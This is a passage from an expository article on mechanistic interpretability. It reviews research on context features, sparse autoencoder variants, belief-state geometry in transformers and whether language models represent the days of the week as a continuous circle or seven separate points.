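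$$p = \frac{\sum_D a_D}{\sum_D n_D} ,$$

which is the average of $q_D$ over all documents, weighted by their length.

A hypothetical corpus has 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. One hundred documents are in French and the rest are in English, and every document contains ten tokens that begin with the letter k, scattered at random. We can compare the French feature from the first section with a feature for tokens that begin with k.

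| | Text is in French | Token begins with k |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens, out of 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Density over the corpus | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Density within a document | 1 in 100 documents, 0 in the other 9,900 | 0.01 in every document |
| Chance of being active on the next token of the document, if active on this one | 1 | about 0.01 |

A theory in which each feature is active with probability $p$, independently from token to token, treats these two features alike. So does a search for dense latents, because it relies on density over the corpus. With the usual threshold of one token in ten, the search would find a latent for English, whose density is 0.99, but miss one for French, although the two carry the same information in this corpus.

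The two also interfere differently with other features, because the French feature's interference lasts as long as the document does.

### Context neurons

Early evidence for context features came from neurons. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons, and each one computes a single number from the residual stream and writes a multiple of a fixed direction back into it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that respond to only one feature and expected to find them among context features, for two reasons. First, a feature such as "is French" affects so many predictions that avoiding interference might be worth a whole neuron. Second, context features are harder to represent with shared neurons, because several can be present at once and they may come in degrees. Sharing is easier for two-word phrases because only one can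 end at a given token, so neurons that respond to many different phrases seldom have to represent two at once.

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activity over a whole text and searched for single neurons whose average predicted the text's language, programming language or source. A neuron that responded only to French nouns could pass this test, so they also recorded activity on every token. Some neurons were active almost exclusively in French text, in code written in Go, or in US patent documents. One responded to the word "return", which many programming languages share, only in Go code. Such context neurons may therefore help a model distinguish identical tokens that need different continuations.

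To test whether the models use these neurons, they fixed one neuron at zero and measured the loss, the model's prediction error. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70M model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model, which has about 524,000.

The effect shrank by a factor of 40 while the number of neurons grew by a factor of about 44. This would be roughly expected if both models used a similar share of their neurons for French, since each of those neurons would then matter less in the larger model. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and part of the drop could also come from larger models replacing one coarse neuron with several specific ones, a process Gurnee and colleagues describe.

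They also warn that it is very hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one feature. The French neuron was active on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons were inactive inside comments. A neuron might also respond to a feature too rare to appear in a sample. Even a neuron that responded only to French would not give the feature its own dimension in the residual stream, because the direction the neuron writes to can overlap with other directions.

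### Persistence at a lag

A context feature should remain in the residual stream long after it first appears. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for the latents of ordinary SAEs, which process each token separately. Let $s_j(t)$ be the projection of the activation at token $t$ onto the direction of latent $j$. The persistence of the latent at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

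$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E[\, s_j(t+\tau) \mid j \text{ active at } t \,] - E[s_j]}{E[\, s_j(t) \mid j \text{ active at } t \,] - E[s_j]} ,$$

where $E[s_j]$ is the average projection over all tokens. Suppose that the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 9 on tokens where the latent is active and 3 on tokens 50 places later. Then $R_j(50) = (3-1)/(9-1) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the rise remains. A perfectly steady French feature would have a persistence of 1 until the document ended, while the feature for the letter k would drop to about 0 at the next token.

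Luo and colleagues applied this measure to Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they joined sentences from different documents into sequences, which keeps each sentence intact but breaks the continuity of the document. In both models and with two types of SAE, persistence faded more slowly in the natural texts than in the shuffled ones, so some of the persistence depends on the wider document. However, the measure can't show that the latent's own feature persists, because a projection also stays high if other features with overlapping directions remain active, perhaps those for related topics.

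In a second experiment, they tested whether past latents help to reconstruct later activations. They took an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ and added a contribution from the latents that were active $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}'_t = \hat{x}_t + \sum_j c_j\, a_j(t-\tau)\, w_j .$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $w_j$ is its direction, and $c_j$ is a weight fitted separately for each lag. The added term reduced the error on held-out text, but the reduction shrank as the lag grew.

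With thousands of fitted weights, the term might lower the error even without any information about the particular text, for example by adding a typical mixture of directions to every token. Luo and colleagues ruled this out with a control that kept the same activations as targets but took the past latents from shuffled documents. The improvement disappeared. In the natural texts, the fitted weights were mostly positive, so past latents mainly added to the reconstruction along their own directions. One possible reason is that these SAEs use only about 20 latents per token, so a weak context signal may be left out on some tokens, and the past activations would then restore it.

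Their Persistent SAE builds this carry-over into the dictionary. Each latent has a state $h_j$, which the decoder uses in place of the latent's current activation:

$$h_j(t) = \lambda_j\, h_j(t-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t) .$$

Training sets the coefficient $\lambda_j$ for each latent separately. Once a latent stops being active, its state halves every token if $\lambda_j$ is 0.5, about every 69 tokens if it is 0.99, and about every 693 tokens at the upper limit of 0.999. Most of the 16,384 latents learned short timescales, and a small number learned long ones. The reconstructions were about as good as those of ordinary SAEs.

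The slow latents carry much of the information about topic. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject at each token. A probe on the slowest latents did nearly as well as one on latents chosen using the subject labels. A running average of past activations would carry some of this information in any SAE, but they report that adding one to an already trained SAE worked less well than learning the latents and timescales together.

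Slow latents were harder to explain from the tokens on which they were most active. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents in Gemma and used those descriptions to predict the latents' activity. Its predictions scored 0.79 for the slowest 1% of latents and 0.89 for the fastest half. Slow latents were active unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions, which reveal little about a passage's topic. A description based on individual tokens may miss a feature of the whole passage.

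### Averages over turns and chunks

Other SAEs build in different assumptions about how features change over a text. Temporal SAEs (Bhalla and colleagues) reserve a group of latents for high-level content. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Token Scale*, training rewards these latents for activating similarly on neighbouring tokens, while the whole dictionary still reconstructs each token. The designer decides in advance how many latents should change slowly. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, the reserved latents and the rest did not differ clearly in measured persistence, so the reward may not reliably separate slow features from fast ones.

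Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, removed the variation between tokens before training. They averaged the residual stream over one turn of a conversation, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant, and trained an ordinary SAE on the averages. If $q_i$ is the density of feature $i$ within the turn and $\bar f_i$ its average value when active, the average activation in the standard model is

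$$\bar x = \sum_i q_i\, \bar f_i\, w_i .$$

In the average, a feature active on every token keeps its full strength, and one active on a hundredth of the tokens keeps a hundredth of it. Der and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from a signal. The average can't distinguish a feature with value 1 on every token from one with value 10 on a tenth of them, so a turn-averaged latent need not be a context feature in the strict sense. This insensitivity suits their purpose, because they found that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions, and a reward for smoothness between neighbouring tokens would discourage that.

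They trained these SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and measured squared error as a share of the activations' squared length. On turn averages, the new SAE had an error of 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary SAE trained on single tokens. On single tokens, the ordinary SAE had an error of 0.162, while the new one had an error of 1.799, which is worse than outputting all zeros. A nested version, in which half of the latents also had to reconstruct the averages, came close to the best result on both, with errors of 0.116 on turn averages and 0.167 on single tokens.

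In one example from Der and colleagues, an assistant wrongly claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the ordinary SAE had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand because the contrast was clear, so the examples don't show how often averaging helps.

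Wang and colleagues averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average of the chunk it receives. Word choice and formatting can survive averaging, so they also trained a Cross-Chunk SAE, which receives one chunk and predicts the average of its neighbour in the same document. A Joint-Chunk SAE combines both tasks. They ran the language model on each chunk separately, so attention could not copy information from the first chunk into the second. Anything that helps the prediction must therefore be recoverable from both texts. In an uninterrupted document, a signal may persist because the later text still supports it or because attention carries it forward. The persistence that Luo and colleagues measured includes both effects.

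In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of those in the Mean-Chunk SAE responded to a stable concept that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% in a standard SAE. The Cross-Chunk SAE did best at matching two passages from the same document when they had few words in common. Its latents also persisted most from one chunk to the next, relative to pairs of chunks from different documents. This persistence is partly due to Cross-Chunk training, which directly rewards latents that carry information about the neighbouring chunk.

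| Type of SAE | Assumption about change over tokens | Main reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A reserved group of latents changes little between neighbouring tokens | Correct passage among the top five in 64.1% of the matching tests by Wang and colleagues, the best result for an SAE trained on single tokens |
| Persistent | Each latent fades at its own learned rate | Slow latents identify the current subject without labels |
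| Turn-averaged | The average over a turn holds the content of interest | Error on turn averages of 0.097, against 0.355 for an ordinary SAE |
| Mean-Chunk | The average over a chunk holds the content of interest | Twice the share of high-level latents; 66% of backtracking steps in reasoning detected after removal of cue words, against under 5% |
| Cross-Chunk | The content of interest is what neighbouring chunks share | Correct passage among the top five in 77.0% of matching tests |

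The gains come from different tests and mostly different models, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. All of them find more document-level information than an ordinary SAE does, but each selects for the kind of change it assumes. The evidence that context persists in the model itself comes mainly from the ordinary SAEs that Luo and colleagues measured, because those SAEs were not trained to favor persistence.

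### Context-binding latents

All these methods assume that a latent means the same thing in every document. The context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B may be an exception. These dense latents, mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long runs of consecutive tokens, and token position alone cannot explain their activity. Each one seems to track a specific subject within a text, but the subject changes from text to text.

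These latents come in antipodal pairs, like most dense latents, and the active latent in a pair often switches when the text changes topic. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, was active on the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. A pair in layer 13 separated children's mental health from mentions of a podcast in one text, and a restaurant chain's promotions from financial measures in another.

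Sun and colleagues ran a steering test to find out whether these directions affect what the model writes:

1. They gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had been active for five or more tokens in a row.
2. The model wrote a continuation without any intervention.
3. They removed the residual stream's component in the subspace of the pair and added the direction of one latent, at twice the strength it had shown in the passage. The model then wrote another continuation, and they repeated this step for the other latent.
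4. A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the phrases for the first latent, more like those for the second, or unclear.

The unaltered continuation may already favor one of the two subjects, so they counted flips, the cases in which steering changed the judgment. If steering had no consistent effect, roughly half of the flips should go in the intended direction. They classed a pair as context-binding if more than 75% did, and the figure for the layer 13 pair was 81.5%.

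They then judged the continuations again, using phrases that had activated the same latents in other documents. Across the 11 pairs they list, the share of unclear judgments was 2.4% to 5.1% with examples from the same text and 53.1% to 79.8% with examples from other documents. For the pair 7541 and 2009, it rose from 4.3% to 71.1%. The 11 pairs were among the most successful in the steering test, so they may not be typical of dense latents in the middle layers.

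Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may act as a register, a place in the residual stream that holds the current subject. The meaning of each end of the line would then depend on the document. In the casino text, a positive value would stand for the casino and a negative one for the sale, but these meanings would not carry over to the next text.

The latents may instead represent a general property that is hard to put into words. For example, a direction that separated descriptions of things from reports of events would pick out different subjects in each document, and steering along it would bring up whichever subject fitted. Sun and colleagues say they can't exclude this reading, but they take the specific content of the steered continuations as support for binding.

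The unclear judgments are evidence against a fixed, concrete meaning. If the latent represented casinos, for example, its examples from other documents would have included casinos, which the judge could have recognised. The judgments are much weaker evidence for choosing between the two remaining readings, since examples of a property that is hard to name would also look unrelated to the continuation. The automatic descriptions of latent 7541 are weak evidence for a general property. Given examples from one text, the language model wrote descriptions as narrow as a particular book series or band. Given examples from different texts, it wrote vague ones, and seven of the ten that Sun and colleagues print contain the word "specific", as in references to specific named entities. The latent may respond to specific things as such, or the language model may have used the word for lack of a better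 description.

A stronger test would put the same two subjects in many documents and vary their order and the surrounding text. Each subject should stay at the same end of the line if the line represents a general property, but the two should be able to swap ends if it is a register, for example according to which comes first.

The answer matters for the superposition model, in which every feature has a fixed direction. A general property fits that model as one dense feature whose value can be positive or negative. A register would let one direction represent many concepts in turn, so the number of directions would no longer limit the number of concepts. A linear readout could still recover the register's value, but identifying the concept would require further information from elsewhere in the residual stream.

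### A belief as a point in a triangle

A model has to build up evidence for a context feature across tokens. For example, no single token establishes that a text is in French, because names and borrowed words occur in other languages. One theory treats the text as the output of a hidden process and predicts that the model tracks the probability of each state the process might be in, given the tokens so far. "Belief state" is the technical term for this probability distribution.

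The usual formal setting is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token with each move. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}} ,$$

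where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. The process has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer who knows the rules but not the starting point would update as follows.

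| Tokens so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random bit is due | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities always add up to 1, so two numbers determine the belief, and every possible belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. A high probability for one state leaves little for the others, so the two coordinates depend on each other and don't separate into independent features. In general, beliefs about a process with $n$ hidden states need up to $n-1$ dimensions.

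The belief also has a value on every token. Even complete uncertainty, the point in the middle of the triangle, affects the prediction. Once the observer in the example has found its place in the cycle, the belief moves from corner to corner, so a constant can't correct a readout for the belief, just as it can't for position.

The French feature is a simpler case because the hidden state has only two values and never changes within a document. If 1% of documents are in French and each of the first few tokens is ten times as likely in French as in English, the odds of French start at 1 to 99 and grow tenfold with each token. The probability rises from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%, then barely changes. In an English document, it soon falls close to zero and stays there. Except near the beginning of the text, a belief about a fixed property of the document therefore behaves almost like a sparse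 context feature, unlike a belief about a state that keeps changing, which stays dense.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on a three-state process called Mess3. The correct beliefs about the process's current state form a fractal in the triangle of possible beliefs, rather than a few points. After training, the researchers calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to these beliefs. The map identified a two-dimensional subspace in which the activations reproduced the fractal.

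A linear map from 64 dimensions might produce an impressive picture by chance, so they ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network trained on it might represent only its next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction, like three of the five rows in the table above. After the linear map, distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2$, the share of variance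 explained, was 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions only loosely (0.31). The network therefore also represented information about later tokens. That information was spread over several layers and was incomplete in the last one, where only the next prediction matters.

A high $R^2$ from a linear probe doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to track beliefs, because probes on untrained networks can also score highly. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trains transformers on hidden processes that influence each other. Its linear probes reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. In many simple processes, recent tokens largely determine the belief, and even random weights preserve information about recent tokens.

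### Belief states in language models

Nobody can write down the hidden variables behind the text that language models learn from, so researchers test the models on prompts generated by a known process. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions came close to the true distribution. Its activations varied smoothly with the mean and the standard deviation, tracing a curve in the residual stream for each. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predictions moved quickly to the new mean but became much broader, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

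Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's belief directly. They moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway along a straight line towards those for a mean of 700, expecting the model to predict a distribution around 500 with the same spread. The predictions did centre on 500 but were far too broad. Moving along the curve of activations preserved the spread much better. They conclude that a single linear direction is often inadequate to describe such a belief.

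This result may be compatible with the linear layout in the small transformers, although the two seem to conflict. If the residual stream is linear in probabilities, the point halfway between "the mean is 300" and "the mean is 700" represents even odds of each. If each distribution has a standard deviation of 100, the mixture has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, which is also far too broad. Beliefs that are certain of a single mean would be the corners of a high-dimensional shape, and a path through successive corners is curved even when the space of probabilities is flat. If this explains the result, the steered predictions should have two peaks, as the mixture does.

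*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer counterpart to the original experiment. The researchers prompted six open language models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. They designed most of these processes themselves, so the processes were unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process. The same probes failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs or replaced them with random ones.

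Because the baseline in untrained networks is high, the interventions are stronger evidence than the probe results. They replaced the belief in the subspace that the probe had found. Inserting the correct belief left the predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse, so the models use this subspace when they predict. But the predictions were only moderately good, typically matching a simple predictor that looks at the last three to five letters. They also took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to level off, far more context than most documents provide.

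*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained only on the resulting text had to infer the active direction from its faint effects on word choice.

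A linear probe recovered the correct belief over the eight states with an $R^2$ of 0.49, and its best guess was right on 57.7% of tokens. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the process would be right on 76.2%. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random to any of the other seven states, scored an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first model's success therefore came from recognising the current state, and only a small part from learning which states tend to follow which.

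Jerpelea separates the geometry of beliefs from the geometry of the states. A belief over eight states is a point in a seven-dimensional shape, regardless of how the states relate to one another. But the average activations for the eight states showed traces of their ring order. The best-fitting circle explained 38% of the variance in these averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519. The previous state is always a neighbour on the ring, so memory of the preceding text can produce part of an apparent ring. Jerpelea therefore used only the tokens before the first change of state. The same caution applies to circles of weekdays, since preceding text can shift those activations too.

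### Beliefs with independent parts

Real text depends on many hidden variables, such as language, topic and tone. If a network tracked a probability for every combination of their values, the number of dimensions would grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, two independent variables with three states each have nine combinations, which take eight dimensions to track. A network can instead track each variable separately in two dimensions, for a total of four, without losing information, because the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

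In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents several hidden processes jointly or separately. They ran five processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional state, and merged their outputs into one of 432 possible tokens. The network received only the merged tokens. A joint representation would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while separate representations would vary in $5 \times (3-1) = 10$ dimensions in total.

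During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10, while the joint representation would have needed 135. Linear maps recovered the belief for each process, and the processes occupied orthogonal subspaces. The main network's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so lack of space could have forced the network to separate the processes. But a network with 480 dimensions, enough for either representation, gave similar results.

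Separate representations lose no information only if the processes stay independent once the observer has seen the token. When the researchers added dependencies that broke this condition, the networks still learned the separate representation first, although it was less accurate, and added dimensions later in training. Most of these experiments used sequences of only eight tokens, but longer sequences gave similar results. For a real language model, nobody knows what the hidden variables are or how nearly independent they are, so a calculation like the one that gave 242 against 10 is not yet possible.

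## Days of the week: a circle or seven separate points

The days of the week are the best-studied candidate for a multidimensional feature in a language model. Their order repeats, and in several models the activations for the day names lie in that order around a circle. Researchers disagree about whether this circle is a continuous feature or seven separate points.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. Their method depends on how an SAE would handle a circular feature. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would then have to be active on nearly every token that involves the feature, and the training penalty discourages this. A large SAE is more likely to learn many latents with directions spread around the circle at small angles to one another. A group of latents with similar directions may therefore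 belong to one multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues used this idea in three steps:

1. They grouped the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. For each group, they reconstructed activations from the latents in that group alone, skipping tokens on which none was active.
3. They projected the reconstructions onto pairs of principal components, then inspected the plots or computed the separability and mixture scores.

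*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* sorted about 25,000 sparse autoencoder latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups. One group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first tracked the strength of the representation, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

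They also ranked all 1,000 groups by the product of the separability score and one minus the mixture score. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores moved the months to 105th, so the scores are better for listing candidates than for identifying circles automatically.

In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a similar method produced about 2,700 groups. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them by hand, and only the days and the months were clearly interesting. The circles also included tokens for the weekend, between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January.

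### Whether models use the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with these circles by asking the models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Pairing each of the seven days with each duration from one to seven days gave 49 prompts. A similar task with months gave 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
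| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. The larger models failed when Engels and colleagues wrote the same kind of problem as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

The two larger models made different kinds of mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about weekdays, 13 were one day early, and of its 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month early. A model that easily confused neighbouring values would make such errors, but so would one that miscounted by one. Of Llama's 20 wrong answers about weekdays, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, whatever the correct answer was, so they don't look like confusion between neighbouring days on a circle.

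The main evidence comes from interventions. Engels and colleagues numbered the days from 0 to 6 and gave day $\alpha$ the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

on a circle. They then fitted a linear probe from the five leading principal components of the activations to these points. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation on the day token to Thursday's point in the plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer that the new day would make correct, so a negative number means that the intervention worked.

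In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about a different day. Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing the five leading components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

They repeated the test in Mistral with the plane they had found through the SAE. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 for the SAE plane and −2.58 for the probe fitted to the task. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the task probe had no effect (0.029). The SAE had learned its plane from general text, so these results are good evidence that the plane is more than a product of the arithmetic prompts.

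The answer also has a circular representation. Engels and colleagues took the activations on the last token of the prompt in layer 25 of Mistral and subtracted everything a regression could predict from the starting day and the duration separately. The remainder formed a circle in the order of the answers.

These experiments show that changing the position in the plane is enough to change the answer. They don't show that the models normally ignore the other dimensions, because the intervention replaced those dimensions with averages. They also provide little evidence about whether the feature is continuous. In one test, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points all over the plane, out to twice the circle's radius, and found that Mistral's preferred answer depended on the angle. But they recorded only the day with the highest logit, so the plane would divide into regions for separate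 days whether or not the underlying feature was continuous.

### The case for a continuous circle

In the original plots, the day names sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that would fall between the corners, as Olah had suggested. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", and projected the activations from layer 30 onto the plane of the weekdays. The activations for the early phrases shifted towards Monday and those for the late ones towards Wednesday. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

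In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used steering to argue for continuity. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day comes a given number of days after another. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points. They then fitted a spline, a smooth curve, through all seven points to form a closed loop.

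Researchers steered the model from one answer to another by replacing the activation with 50 successive points along a path, and recorded the output probabilities. On the curved path, the probability moved smoothly through the days in between. On a straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation.

They measured this difference with a second curve, fitted through the model's average output probabilities for the seven answers. Outputs that stay close to this curve resemble those the model produces without intervention. For days, the total deviation from this curve was 0.34 with curved steering and 0.93 with straight steering. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. Distances between days along the activation curve had a correlation of $r = 0.99$ with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line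 distances between activations.

They then worked in the other direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting activation path followed the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

Wurgaft and colleagues show that the arrangement of the days in activation space matches their arrangement in the model's outputs. Their evidence about the space between the days is weaker, because both curves interpolate between seven averages. A low deviation between Monday and Tuesday means the steered output resembles a blend of the outputs for the two days. It doesn't show that the model produces activations between those days on its own.

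### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the space between the days directly. They argue that a representation is continuous only if intermediate activations occur naturally and affect the model in ways that fit intermediate values of the concept.

They built the ring the same way, as a spline through seven averages, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Most of their sensitivity tests used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided arithmetic questions because these force the model to output a day name, which might itself make the representation look discrete. Day names received 74% of the probability after the arithmetic prompts and 2% after the sentences. In these sentences, they steered the activation on the day token at layer 2 and measured the effect on the final full stop, at layer 28 in Llama and Mistral and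 layer 42 in GPT-2 XL.

The first test measured sensitivity, or how strongly a small change in the early activation $x$ affects the late activation $y$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of all the partial derivatives $\partial y_a / \partial x_b$, and its Frobenius norm,

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} \left(\frac{\partial y_a}{\partial x_b}\right)^2} ,$$

combines the effects of changes in every direction. Earlier studies had found that natural activations often lie on plateaus where small changes have little effect, with sharp boundaries between them. If the whole ring were in natural use, its sensitivity should be fairly even. Gupta and colleagues instead found seven minima, one at each day. The areas of low sensitivity extended outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel.

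The next table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

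The contrast is large only for movement along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it doesn't appear in any other direction. This fits the results of steering around the ring in equal increments, where the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The transitions between days became sharper in later layers.

The pattern might arise simply because the vocabulary contains seven day names. Removing the 14 tokens for those names, with and without a leading space, from the output made the effect smaller, but its seven peaks remained. The tokens that showed the sevenfold pattern most clearly were unrelated to weekdays.

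#### Clock time

In the second test, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that named a clock time and then a day, and read the activation on the day token. The model represented the hour clearly, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays, and the main direction for clock time was at an angle of 88° to that plane.

Within the plane, early times of day moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the circle represented time continuously, each day would span about 51°, and times near midnight would be about 26° from the middle of the day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activation about as much as times of day did.

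They also tested whether moving around the ring changes the model's estimate of the hour. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the average hour from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a time. Steering halfway towards a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering equally far along the direction that separates late from early phrases, excluding the part along the ring, moved the average 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. A random direction had almost no effect. The model therefore uses a representation of the hour attached to the day token, but it is not the position on the ring.

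#### Uncertainty

Points between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that gave varying weight to two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activation at the final full stop. As the sentences favoured one day less strongly, the activation moved towards the centre along the spoke (the line from the centre to a day) of one of the two days. For pairs two days apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43, where the ring has radius 1. The angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

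If Llama's layout of the days were linear in the probabilities, as the layout of belief states is in small transformers, even odds between Monday and Wednesday would lie at the same angle as Tuesday. The Llama activations instead formed two clusters, one near Monday and one near Wednesday.

Two details weaken this test. The clusters for neighbouring days, which matter most for studying the spaces between days, were too close together to separate cleanly. The activations also came from the end of the sentence, several tokens after the day names. Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens, so using activations from the day token might have given a clearer result.

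#### Ordinary text

In the last test, Gupta and colleagues looked for any natural input that would fill the gaps. They took 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Activations for the same day were widely scattered in the plane of the ring. They were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps at first appear to be full.

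To find the cause of the scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. This gave seven activations $a_{c,d}$ for every context $c$, one for each day $d$. They then subtracted the average of the seven:

$$\tilde a_{c,d} = a_{c,d} - \frac{1}{7} \sum_{d'} a_{c,d'} .$$

The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days by the same amount, without rotating the ring.

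The plane therefore contains a component of the context information as well as the weekday. A fixed readout of the day has to be robust to this shift, as to any other interference.

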